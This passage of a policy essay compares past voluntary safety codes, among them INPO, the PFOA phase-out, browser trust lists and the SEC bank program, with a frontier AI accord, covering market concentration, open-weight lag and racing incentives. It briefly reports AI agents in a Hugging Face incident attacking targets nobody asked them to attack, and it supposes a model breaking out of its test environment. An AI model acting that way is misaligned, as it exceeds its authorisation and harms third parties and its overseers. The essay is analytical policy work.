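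Executives seem to take this seriously. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Jim von Suskil of NRG Energy said chief executives were "really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results. Another executive said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." Small numbers presumably help, because twenty-six chief executives can meet in one room and remember who had a bad grade last year. That would be harder for the 180 or so members of Responsible Care.

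The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, reviews INPO's ratings at least once a year and charges lower premiums to sites with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else. None had tried by 2010, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any that did.

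If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the member. INPO reported in 2007 that it had never needed to do this, but that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up a damaged plant, so a utility without insurance might have to shut down its reactors. The private sanction therefore gets much of its force from a legal requirement.

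### What INPO owed to the regulator

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every reactor and can order it to shut down. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, treats the nuclear industry as a surprising success for self-regulation. But Rees also called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning that utilities listened to INPO partly because they knew the NRC might step in if they didn't.

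The NRC had to step in at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant that Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report serious safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections, met with the company and sent letters, but was not satisfied with the company's response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan. A panel convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

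INPO found the problems at Peach Bottom and its criticism helped to remove the executives, as defenders of self-regulation can reasonably point out. But two years of pressure from INPO had not fixed the plant, and the industry had no power of its own to close it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that INPO got the executives fired by passing damning information to the NRC. Other utilities then had good reason to respond to INPO, since they had seen that executives who ignored it could lose their jobs.

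The two organisations still work this way. INPO keeps each plant's grade from the public, but it meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Secrecy probably makes managers more candid with the inspectors. It also means the public has to trust INPO to report a bad plant, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether an organisation funded by the utilities can be impartial.

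INPO's figures for the industry's performance are impressive:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns a year at a typical plant | 6 | 0 |
| Radiation dose to workers, and industrial accident rate | – | one seventh of the 1980s level |

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Reactors also earn more money when they run more of the time, which would have encouraged some of these improvements without a code. Inspectors could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the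 NRC had visited the plant.

The years before the accident are a better test of whether small numbers were enough. The industry had about as many utilities in 1978 as in 1980, but according to Rees, as quoted by the oil spill commission, each had behaved like an "island unto itself". They already had a financial reason to care about one another's safety because, as Trout points out, a 1975 law made every reactor owner share the cost of any very large accident after it happened. Yet they did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The accident did not change the number of firms, but it made the danger vivid, turned the public against nuclear power and made much stricter regulation likely.

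The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) summarises a meeting at which experts discussed how developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. They suggested that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator. If the NRC weakens, researchers may eventually learn how well INPO works without a strong regulator.

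### Why utilities could afford to help one another

Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in their own regions. Duke Power lost no customers in the Carolinas by lending an engineer to a struggling plant in Pennsylvania, and its help reduced the risk of another accident, which would have brought a backlash against Duke too. These conditions are close to ideal for cooperation, because each firm benefits from its rivals' care and loses almost nothing by helping them.

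James Ellis, who used to run INPO, doubts that other industries can copy it. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, gives several reasons: one accident transformed the whole industry, and the utilities competed less than most firms, used essentially the same technology, and had no secrets to protect from one another. He also credits a strong leader, Bill Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory.

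INPO was already operating when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. It reported in 2007 that utilities had kept sharing safety information even where they competed. They agreed to keep cost and marketing data private, and not to use what they learned through INPO to gain a commercial advantage. It may be easier to keep such a system going under competition than to start one.

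The oil industry had more trouble. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the oil spill commission recommended a safety institute like INPO but foresaw obstacles. Oil companies used many different technologies, might not want a rival's engineer on their rigs, and wanted assurance that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission also insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's lobby group. In 2011 the industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside the API.

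Frontier developers resemble the oil companies more than the utilities in most of these respects. They compete for the same customers and guard the details of how they train their models. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks the developers share a reputation much as the utilities did, but says the Frontier Model Forum "has a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

### Eight companies and one chemical

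Manufacturers used PFOA, an industrial chemical, to make nonstick coatings and other products. It hardly breaks down in the environment, stays in human blood for years and harms laboratory animals. In January 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked eight major companies to phase it out, and all eight had agreed by March 1. EPA's *Fact Sheet* lists them as Arkema, Asahi, BASF (which took over from Ciba), Clariant, Daikin, 3M/Dyneon, DuPont and Solvay Solexis.

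The promise was unusually specific. In the EPA's original wording, each company would cut PFOA and related chemicals in both its factory releases and its products by 95% from its 2000 level by 2010, and work towards eliminating them by 2015.

The companies measured their own progress and reported it to the EPA every year. EPA (2006) required them to help develop common laboratory methods, so that one company's 95% would mean the same as another's. They published their overall percentages but gave the agency many of the details in confidence. As a result, outsiders could check some companies' results better than others'. In the final figures summarised in EPA (2017), Asahi reports zero PFOA in its American emissions, while the entry for Arkema states only that it met the program's goals.

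In 2006 the EPA began trying to create a better check by adding PFOA to the Toxics Release Inventory, the public record of factory emissions that King and Lenox had used to study Responsible Care. Companies did not have to report PFOA there until 2020, after Congress had passed a law requiring it and more than four years after the program ended.

All eight companies say they met the goals. Most stopped making and importing the chemicals and switched to alternatives, and others left the business. Government surveys provide independent evidence that suggests a real change. The typical level of PFOA in Americans' blood fell from about 5 micrograms per litre in 1999–2000 to about 4 in the mid-2000s and 1.4 in 2017–2018. The first part of the fall came before the program began, probably in part because 3M, a major producer, had announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA.

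The program had no written penalty for missing a target, but any company that kept releasing PFOA could expect legal action like that DuPont had already faced. In December 2005, a month before the EPA sent its request, DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it withheld information about PFOA's risks. This was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. DuPont had also settled a class action by people whose drinking water its West Virginia plant had contaminated.

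The threat of an outright ban was less convincing. In 1991 a federal court had overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, and the agency had rarely used its power to ban existing chemicals since. Lawsuits and bad publicity may therefore have worried the companies more than new regulation did. The EPA also needed the companies' cooperation, because a contested ban could have taken many years and then failed in court.

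Having only eight companies mainly helped the EPA, which could write to each of them and read eight sets of reports. There is little sign that the companies policed one another.

The program also had two large gaps. One was that the companies promised to give up particular chemicals but not to make sure that the replacements were safe. DuPont replaced PFOA with a chemical it called GenX, which later turned up in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, a source of drinking water for hundreds of thousands of people. In 2021 the EPA concluded from animal studies that GenX could harm the liver at very low doses. An AI developer could likewise keep a promise about the dangers it listed in advance while its next model created a danger that wasn't on the list.

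The other gap was production by companies outside the program, which the EPA still warns may make, import or use PFOA. Wang, Cousins and colleagues (2014), in *Global emission inventories for C4–C14 perfluoroalkyl carboxylic acid (PFCA) homologues*, found that the industrial sources of this family of chemicals had been moving since 2002 from North America, Europe and Japan to other parts of Asia, especially China. Eight companies that dominate an industry when they sign a code can account for much less of it ten years later. Since 2020 the EPA has partly closed this gap in the United States by requiring any company that wants to resume making or importing the chemicals for most uses to notify the agency first and wait for its review.

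### The browser makers and the companies they trust

When someone opens her bank's website, her browser checks a certificate, a small file used to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. If an authority carelessly gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, he can set up a copy of the site that the browser accepts as genuine.

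Dozens of authorities issue certificates, and in general any of them can issue one for any website. A bank that buys its certificate from a careful authority is therefore still at risk if another authority is careless. The authorities share this safety problem, but they also have a reason to cut corners, because checking who owns a website costs money and customers like quick service.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the certificate authorities their software trusts. An authority that one of them removes can no longer sell certificates that work for that company's users. Few website owners would buy a certificate that works in only some browsers, so removal from even one major list can ruin the business. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. The browser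 makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

DigiNotar's failure also showed how long a false certificate could go unnoticed, and engineers at Google designed public logs to fix this. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a copy to a log, which returns a signed receipt. The log's mathematical structure lets outsiders detect whether an old entry has been deleted or altered. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack such receipts. Anyone can now search the logs, so a bank can check for certificates issued in its name.

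The logs helped catch Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec said its staff had made it during testing, and at first reported 23 such certificates. Google's engineers quickly found more in the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find more certificates that should not have existed.

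Two months later, Google's engineers wrote that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated, saying that only 127 certificates were faulty and that they had harmed nobody. Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates anyway. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. By late 2018, Chrome had stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old system.

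Symantec's size still gave it some protection. In early 2015 it had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, so a browser that rejected them overnight would have broken a large part of the web. Browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar almost at once, but they gave Symantec's customers more than a year to replace their certificates. A government might face the same difficulty in suspending a leading AI developer if hospitals and banks depended on that developer's models.

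In this case, small numbers matter among the enforcers, the browser makers. If fifty browser makers had equal market shares, none would want to be the first to reject Symantec, because users would see error messages on thousands of popular websites and switch to another browser. By 2017 Chrome had more than half the market, so Google could act without waiting for the others. Google fits quite well with Olson's account of a large member that provides a shared good by itself.

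The browser makers also didn't have to punish their direct rivals. Like Ford with its suppliers, or the chemical makers with their distributors, they controlled something the certificate authorities needed. Each browser maker could decide alone which authorities to trust, which carries much less antitrust risk than a joint boycott. The two groups are no longer fully separate, since Google now runs its own certificate authority and so helps to judge its competitors.

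In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) used a program they wrote to check certificates against the industry's technical rules. They found that errors had fallen drastically since 2012, to only 0.02% of certificates in 2017. They attributed most of the improvement to a handful of large authorities that consistently issued correct certificates, while many small ones still made regular mistakes. This partly supports the view that large firms are more careful, though automation probably helped the largest ones. The study covers errors in how authorities put certificates together, so it can't show how often criminals obtained one.

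Ordinary audits did less than the logs. The browser makers require every authority to pass a yearly audit by a firm the authority chooses and pays, but Symantec's problems came out mostly through the logs. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on a weak method of signing them. Mozilla then stopped trusting new WoSign certificates and stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, which had audited WoSign. The Accord also relies on auditors the companies choose, but it has nothing like the logs or Mozilla's power to reject an auditor.

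### Does the threat of regulation make firms keep their promises?

Firms may adopt a code to avoid a law they would like less. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this. In the model, citizens who want a law must spend time and money to get it, and firms can prevent the campaign by improving their conduct just enough that it is no longer worth the effort.

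A voluntary code can be a good bargain for the public when a strict law is within reach, but it is almost worthless otherwise. Suppose a strict law would bring the public safety worth 10, and campaigning for it would cost 4. If the firms do nothing, the public gains 6 by campaigning. If the firms voluntarily provide safety worth slightly more than 6, the public is better off not campaigning. Both sides can gain, because the firms avoid the cost of the strict law and the public saves the cost of the campaign. But if Congress is so divided that getting the law would cost 9, the firms need to offer only slightly more than 1.

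The economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the economists treated high membership as a sign that new regulation was more likely. People in those states may also have been less willing to buy from a polluter or work for one, which could explain the result instead. But the result fits the case of INPO, which the utilities founded just as they faced the strictest regulation in their history.

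Mike Johnson called agreement in Congress "elusive" as a reason to welcome a voluntary code, but under this theory it is a reason to expect the Accord to be weak. Public backlash to a serious AI accident could change this quickly, as it did after Three Mile Island, and some developers may already be preparing for that.

Companies may also fail to keep the promises they make. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police their own compliance under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these facilities went on to improve.

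Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their word if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with a bad record were less likely to keep it, which weakens the hope that a code will reform the worst firms in an industry. Facilities that were explicitly threatened with sanctions when they made the promise were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel argue that heavy-handed threats can undermine a firm's own willingness to obey the law. A simpler explanation is that firms that sign under threat never intended to do much.

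These results don't necessarily contradict Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's finding that threats improve behaviour, because a general fear of future laws is different from an official demanding a signature, and both are different from regular inspection. If both studies are right, the prospect of regulation can get firms to act before a law exists, but they are more likely to carry on if somebody keeps checking. The facilities in Short and Toffel's study also had to obey the Clean Air Act, whether or not they made a promise or kept it.

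### Small groups without a strong enforcer

Voluntary codes have also failed among small groups of firms. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set up a voluntary program for the five largest independent investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. According to the oil spill commission, the SEC left the banks largely to assess their own risks. The banks knew one another's business very well, and each had its survival at stake.

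The five investment banks borrowed heavily and misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices. By the end of September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to larger banks, and the other two had placed themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the agency's voluntary supervision program that month and called it "fundamentally flawed". Stricter supervision might not have saved the banks, since some closely regulated lenders failed in the same crisis. But the case seriously weakens the idea that a few firms will be careful because "their companies are at stake". An even smaller group, three German carmakers, colluded over exhaust cleaning.

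Many of the same companies drilled offshore in both American and European waters, under different regulators. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The oil spill commission attributes the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture, not to anything inherent in drilling. Britain requires companies to show how they will control the hazards on each rig. The American regulator had relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, and one industry representative told the commission that these had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could easily meet.

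Working conditions and differences in how countries count accidents may explain part of the gap. Still, a fourfold gap is hard to attribute to the character of the companies, because many of them worked on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Comparing the cases

The table adds Responsible Care, as it was before outside audits began, and the investment banks to the three successes.

| Code | Firms that had to comply | Monitoring | Sanction and who could impose it | Outcome |
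|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 26 utilities in 2010, roughly twice as many in the 1980s | Inspections by INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Bad grades before peers, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance; shutdown by the NRC | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
| PFOA program | 8 companies | Yearly reports to the EPA, partly confidential | None written; penalties and lawsuits in the background | All report meeting the goals; substitutes and foreign production remained |
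| Website certificates | Dozens of authorities | Public logs and yearly audits | Loss of trust, by any of four browser makers | Far fewer technical errors; major offenders removed |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | About 180 companies | Mostly self-assessment | Peer pressure; expulsion on paper | No benefit for pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Investment bank program | 5 banks | Largely the banks' own risk assessments | Little; banks could leave the program | Failure or rescue of several members |

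The number of firms that had to comply does not predict success very well. Dozens of certificate authorities and about fifty utilities improved, while five banks did not. In each successful code, an outsider could learn about bad conduct and had some way to penalize it. Small numbers did help in some places. The EPA had fewer letters to write, the utilities could hold their private meeting, and only a few browser makers had to decide what to do about Symantec. None of the three successes involved a handful of fierce competitors enforcing a burdensome promise on one another without outside help.

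Five cases are too few for statistics, and they aren't a random sample. INPO is famous because it seems to have worked, and the investment banks because they failed. If a code among six firms prevented every accident, researchers might never study it. The cases also differ in almost everything else, including how easily an outsider could see a violation. Anyone can find a false certificate in a public log, but a violation by an AI developer, such as skipping a test, may leave no evidence.

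Such cases can disprove a general claim more easily than they can establish one. The five banks show that small numbers and high stakes do not guarantee careful behaviour. But no list of successes with an outside enforcer could show that an enforcer is always necessary, because one good counterexample would refute that claim. Defenders of the Accord could strengthen their case considerably by finding a case in which a few close competitors kept an expensive safety promise for years, with no regulator, court, insurer or powerful customer ready to punish them for breaking it.

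## Is frontier AI concentrated in the way the argument needs?

A voluntary safety code among a few firms works best when those firms account for nearly all the danger, newcomers struggle to enter, and no member loses much by waiting for the others. Otherwise, firms outside the code can still cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and a member won't pause if it would permanently lose customers to a rival. Frontier AI looks concentrated by the usual measures, but cheaper competitors are a few months behind the leaders, and the leaders are so close together that any of them would lose a lot by waiting.

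### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the few largest firms. Antitrust officials more often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so one large firm counts for more than several small ones with the same combined share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

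The best figures for AI are for computing power, which developers need to train models and to run them for customers. The research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The shares and squares below follow from its central estimates.

| Lab | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
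|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

On these figures, the five labs form a highly concentrated group, but none is close to being Olson's large member, who pays for everyone's safety. If computing power is a fair guide to each lab's stake in the industry, OpenAI would pay for a safety measure by itself only if the total benefit to the five labs was at least three and a half times the cost.

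The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, and shares can change quickly, since OpenAI's computing power grew roughly 17-fold in two years. A bigger problem is that the index depends on who is counted. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five labs together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's share was 12.5%, the five labs would contribute only about 430 points to a worldwide index. Counting only the five labs seems right for dangers that only the newest models create, while the worldwide count seems right for dangers that any competent model can create.

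Ownership of the chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from companies like these. But Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have not signed the Accord, so much of this computing power belongs to companies outside the group that is supposed to police itself.

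Shares of revenue and use are harder to calculate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August and wrote of an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". Two firms that split a market equally would score 5,000 on the index. But they also report that Fireworks, which runs freely downloadable models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API, its paid service for programmers, handled at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks's relative volume, because the OpenAI figure is older and leaves out ChatGPT. Still, it suggests that a group with most of the revenue can have a much smaller share of the use.

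### Competitors that give their models away

Fireworks' business depends on open-weight models, whose published weights anybody can download, run and alter. Chinese companies make most of the best ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American businesses use Chinese models, and their Republican chairs published the results in November. They found that companies from start-ups to Fortune 500 members increasingly choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

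Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the models help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months.

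Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so an index based on revenue would give Alibaba a share of zero for the 80,000 exchanges. A safety code based on the same list of large sellers would miss those exchanges too. Once a developer publishes its weights, it cannot recall the copies other people are running or add safeguards to them. According to the House report, stripping the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

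Developers can evidently enter the field a few months behind the leaders without enormous resources. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the top four models in a widely used ranking on September 1 were closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private, and the next four were open. The best open model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much.

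### How far behind are they?

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's test score and looking back for the first closed model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability, as does Epoch AI with its own index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

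| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

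For most of 2025, AISI had measured open models as 6 to 10 months behind closed ones on hacking, so the open models had gained some ground by July. They seem to have kept it without gaining much more. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matches a closed model from June on three new tests of hacking through simulated networks.

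A model can trail by much more in a dangerous skill than in general ability. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, was only 95 days behind when it came out. Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that when American and British government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking skills in July, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

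The House chairs are more worried, writing that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. They mainly cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is close to six months, and Barry's index puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview. The chairs' stronger point is that a capability Anthropic withheld in April was free to download by September.

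### Who stayed outside

The Accord's six signers are all five labs in Epoch AI's table and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Zuckerberg had circulated the draft beforehand and called it an accord "that the whole industry could come to".

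Amazon's absence from the Accord became more important on December 1, when the company published the weights of Ergo, now the best American open-weight model. Anyone can run Ergo without following the Accord's four layers of controls. No Chinese developer has signed the Accord either.

A different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The United States and China did not join. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to both codes, Google and Meta only to the Accord, and Microsoft only to the Paris Call. If Google's tests revealed a serious problem, neither code would clearly require it to warn Microsoft.

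A company that hasn't signed a code has no reason to wait for the members, and if it is a serious competitor, the members may be less willing to wait for one another. Staying out doesn't prove that a company is careless. Amazon and Microsoft made safety promises in 2023, and a company may stay out because it dislikes the wording or the politics.

### No one wants to slow down alone

The developers' own staff have said publicly that competition makes restraint difficult. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

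The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because the world does not yet have them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. SpaceX was missing, so agreement did not extend to all five of the largest labs.

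The signers were a small minority of the workforce. An early count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab. Still, many senior people signed, and a delay would need their approval.

Amodei made a similar argument in his September essay, warning that commercial incentives could produce "a race to the bottom". He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now sees two reasons to slow down: AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make a model safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not ending training.

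Anthropic is admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, while Amodei leaves limits on the pace of progress to an agreement among the leading developers. He argues that coordination would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic probably loses little ground in the race by admitting evaluators, but it could lose a great deal by slowing down alone.

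The claim that a company cannot slow down alone is somewhat exaggerated, and it gives the company a convenient excuse for carrying on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI remained among the leaders, but a short pause after an accident is much easier to justify to investors than a lasting promise to go slower than Google.

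### Why a few close rivals may race hardest

The leaders' fears are plausible because their best models score almost the same. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 points on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's best scored 166. Epoch AI's average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, or about four months, so 3 points represent roughly six weeks of progress. If Anthropic had made no progress for two months while its rivals continued at that rate, it would have fallen from joint first to last of the three.

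If Anthropic were instead a year ahead of everyone else, it could spend two months on extra tests and still be ten months ahead. Its rivals would also have less reason to cut corners, because skipping two months of tests can put a company in the lead if it is one month behind, but not if it is a year behind.

Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests separates the effect of how evenly matched firms are from the effect of how many there are. Each firm spends money to win a prize, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending, weighted by how effective each firm's spending is. With *n* equal firms and a prize worth *V*, each firm spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². The table gives the results for a prize of $10 billion. The last row assumes that a dollar spent by any of the nineteen distant rivals is a tenth as effective as a dollar spent by the leader.

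| Rivals | Spending by the strongest firm | Spending by all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Three equal firms | $2.2 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Twenty equal firms | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| One leader and nineteen distant rivals | $0.9 billion | $1.9 billion |

Three close rivals together spend more than three times as much as the twenty unequal firms. The leader of the twenty can spend less because no other firm is likely to catch it, and the others spend little because they are unlikely to win. But twenty equal firms spend the most in total, so having few firms does not in itself cause the high spending. This is consistent with the race models that favour concentration, most of which compare small and large groups of similar firms.

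A firm that spends to win is not necessarily reckless, and it could spend some of the money on safety if customers rewarded that. Still, the model shows why a count of firms, or an index built from their shares, is a poor guide to how easily they can wait for one another. The index is highest when one firm dominates and therefore faces little pressure. But among firms of similar size it measures only how many there are, and AI's leaders are few and close.

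### What a lead of a few months can buy

A defender of the Accord can reply that it need not cover everyone. If the newest dangers appear first in five labs' models, a code among those five covers them until the open models catch up. Some would go further. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, notes that only American companies can currently produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow the pace by itself.

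This reply works well for accidents inside the leading labs. If a model breaks out of its test environment because it is unusually capable, that will probably happen first at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the Accord calls for controls against such breakouts. The reply also works fairly well for hacking. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

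But the leaders can use up a lead only once. If they are three months ahead and pause for two while their followers continue, they will be one month ahead, and a second two-month pause would put them behind. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, which is longer than any of the measured lags. This is presumably partly why his plan also includes trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

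If the leaders paused, the followers might slow down too. According to the House chairs, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If this copying matters as much as the chairs believe, a pause would leave the followers with less to copy, and the lead would shrink more slowly. Nobody knows how much more slowly, since the followers would still have their own researchers and everything the leaders had already released.

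A few months also help more against some dangers than others. A bank can install a security patch within days once someone has written it. If a model helps a novice make a pathogen, the defence may be a new vaccine, which usually takes much longer to develop, test and distribute than the four to seven months AISI measured for hacking.

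## Have the AI developers kept their promises?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published much of what they said they would, but some have loosened the promises that could have stopped a model's release, and outsiders often can't tell whether they kept the others. This record largely reflects the developers' incentives. Rivals are only weeks apart, so delaying a release puts a developer at a serious disadvantage, while publishing a report does it very little harm.

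### Scoring the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The eight commitments are too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the White House text. The promise to red-team models became three indicators: whether the company attacked its own models, whether it brought in outsiders to do so, and whether the attacks covered every danger the text lists, such as biological weapons and models that copy themselves. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled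 the disagreements.

The average score was 53%, and no company had a perfect one.

| When they signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
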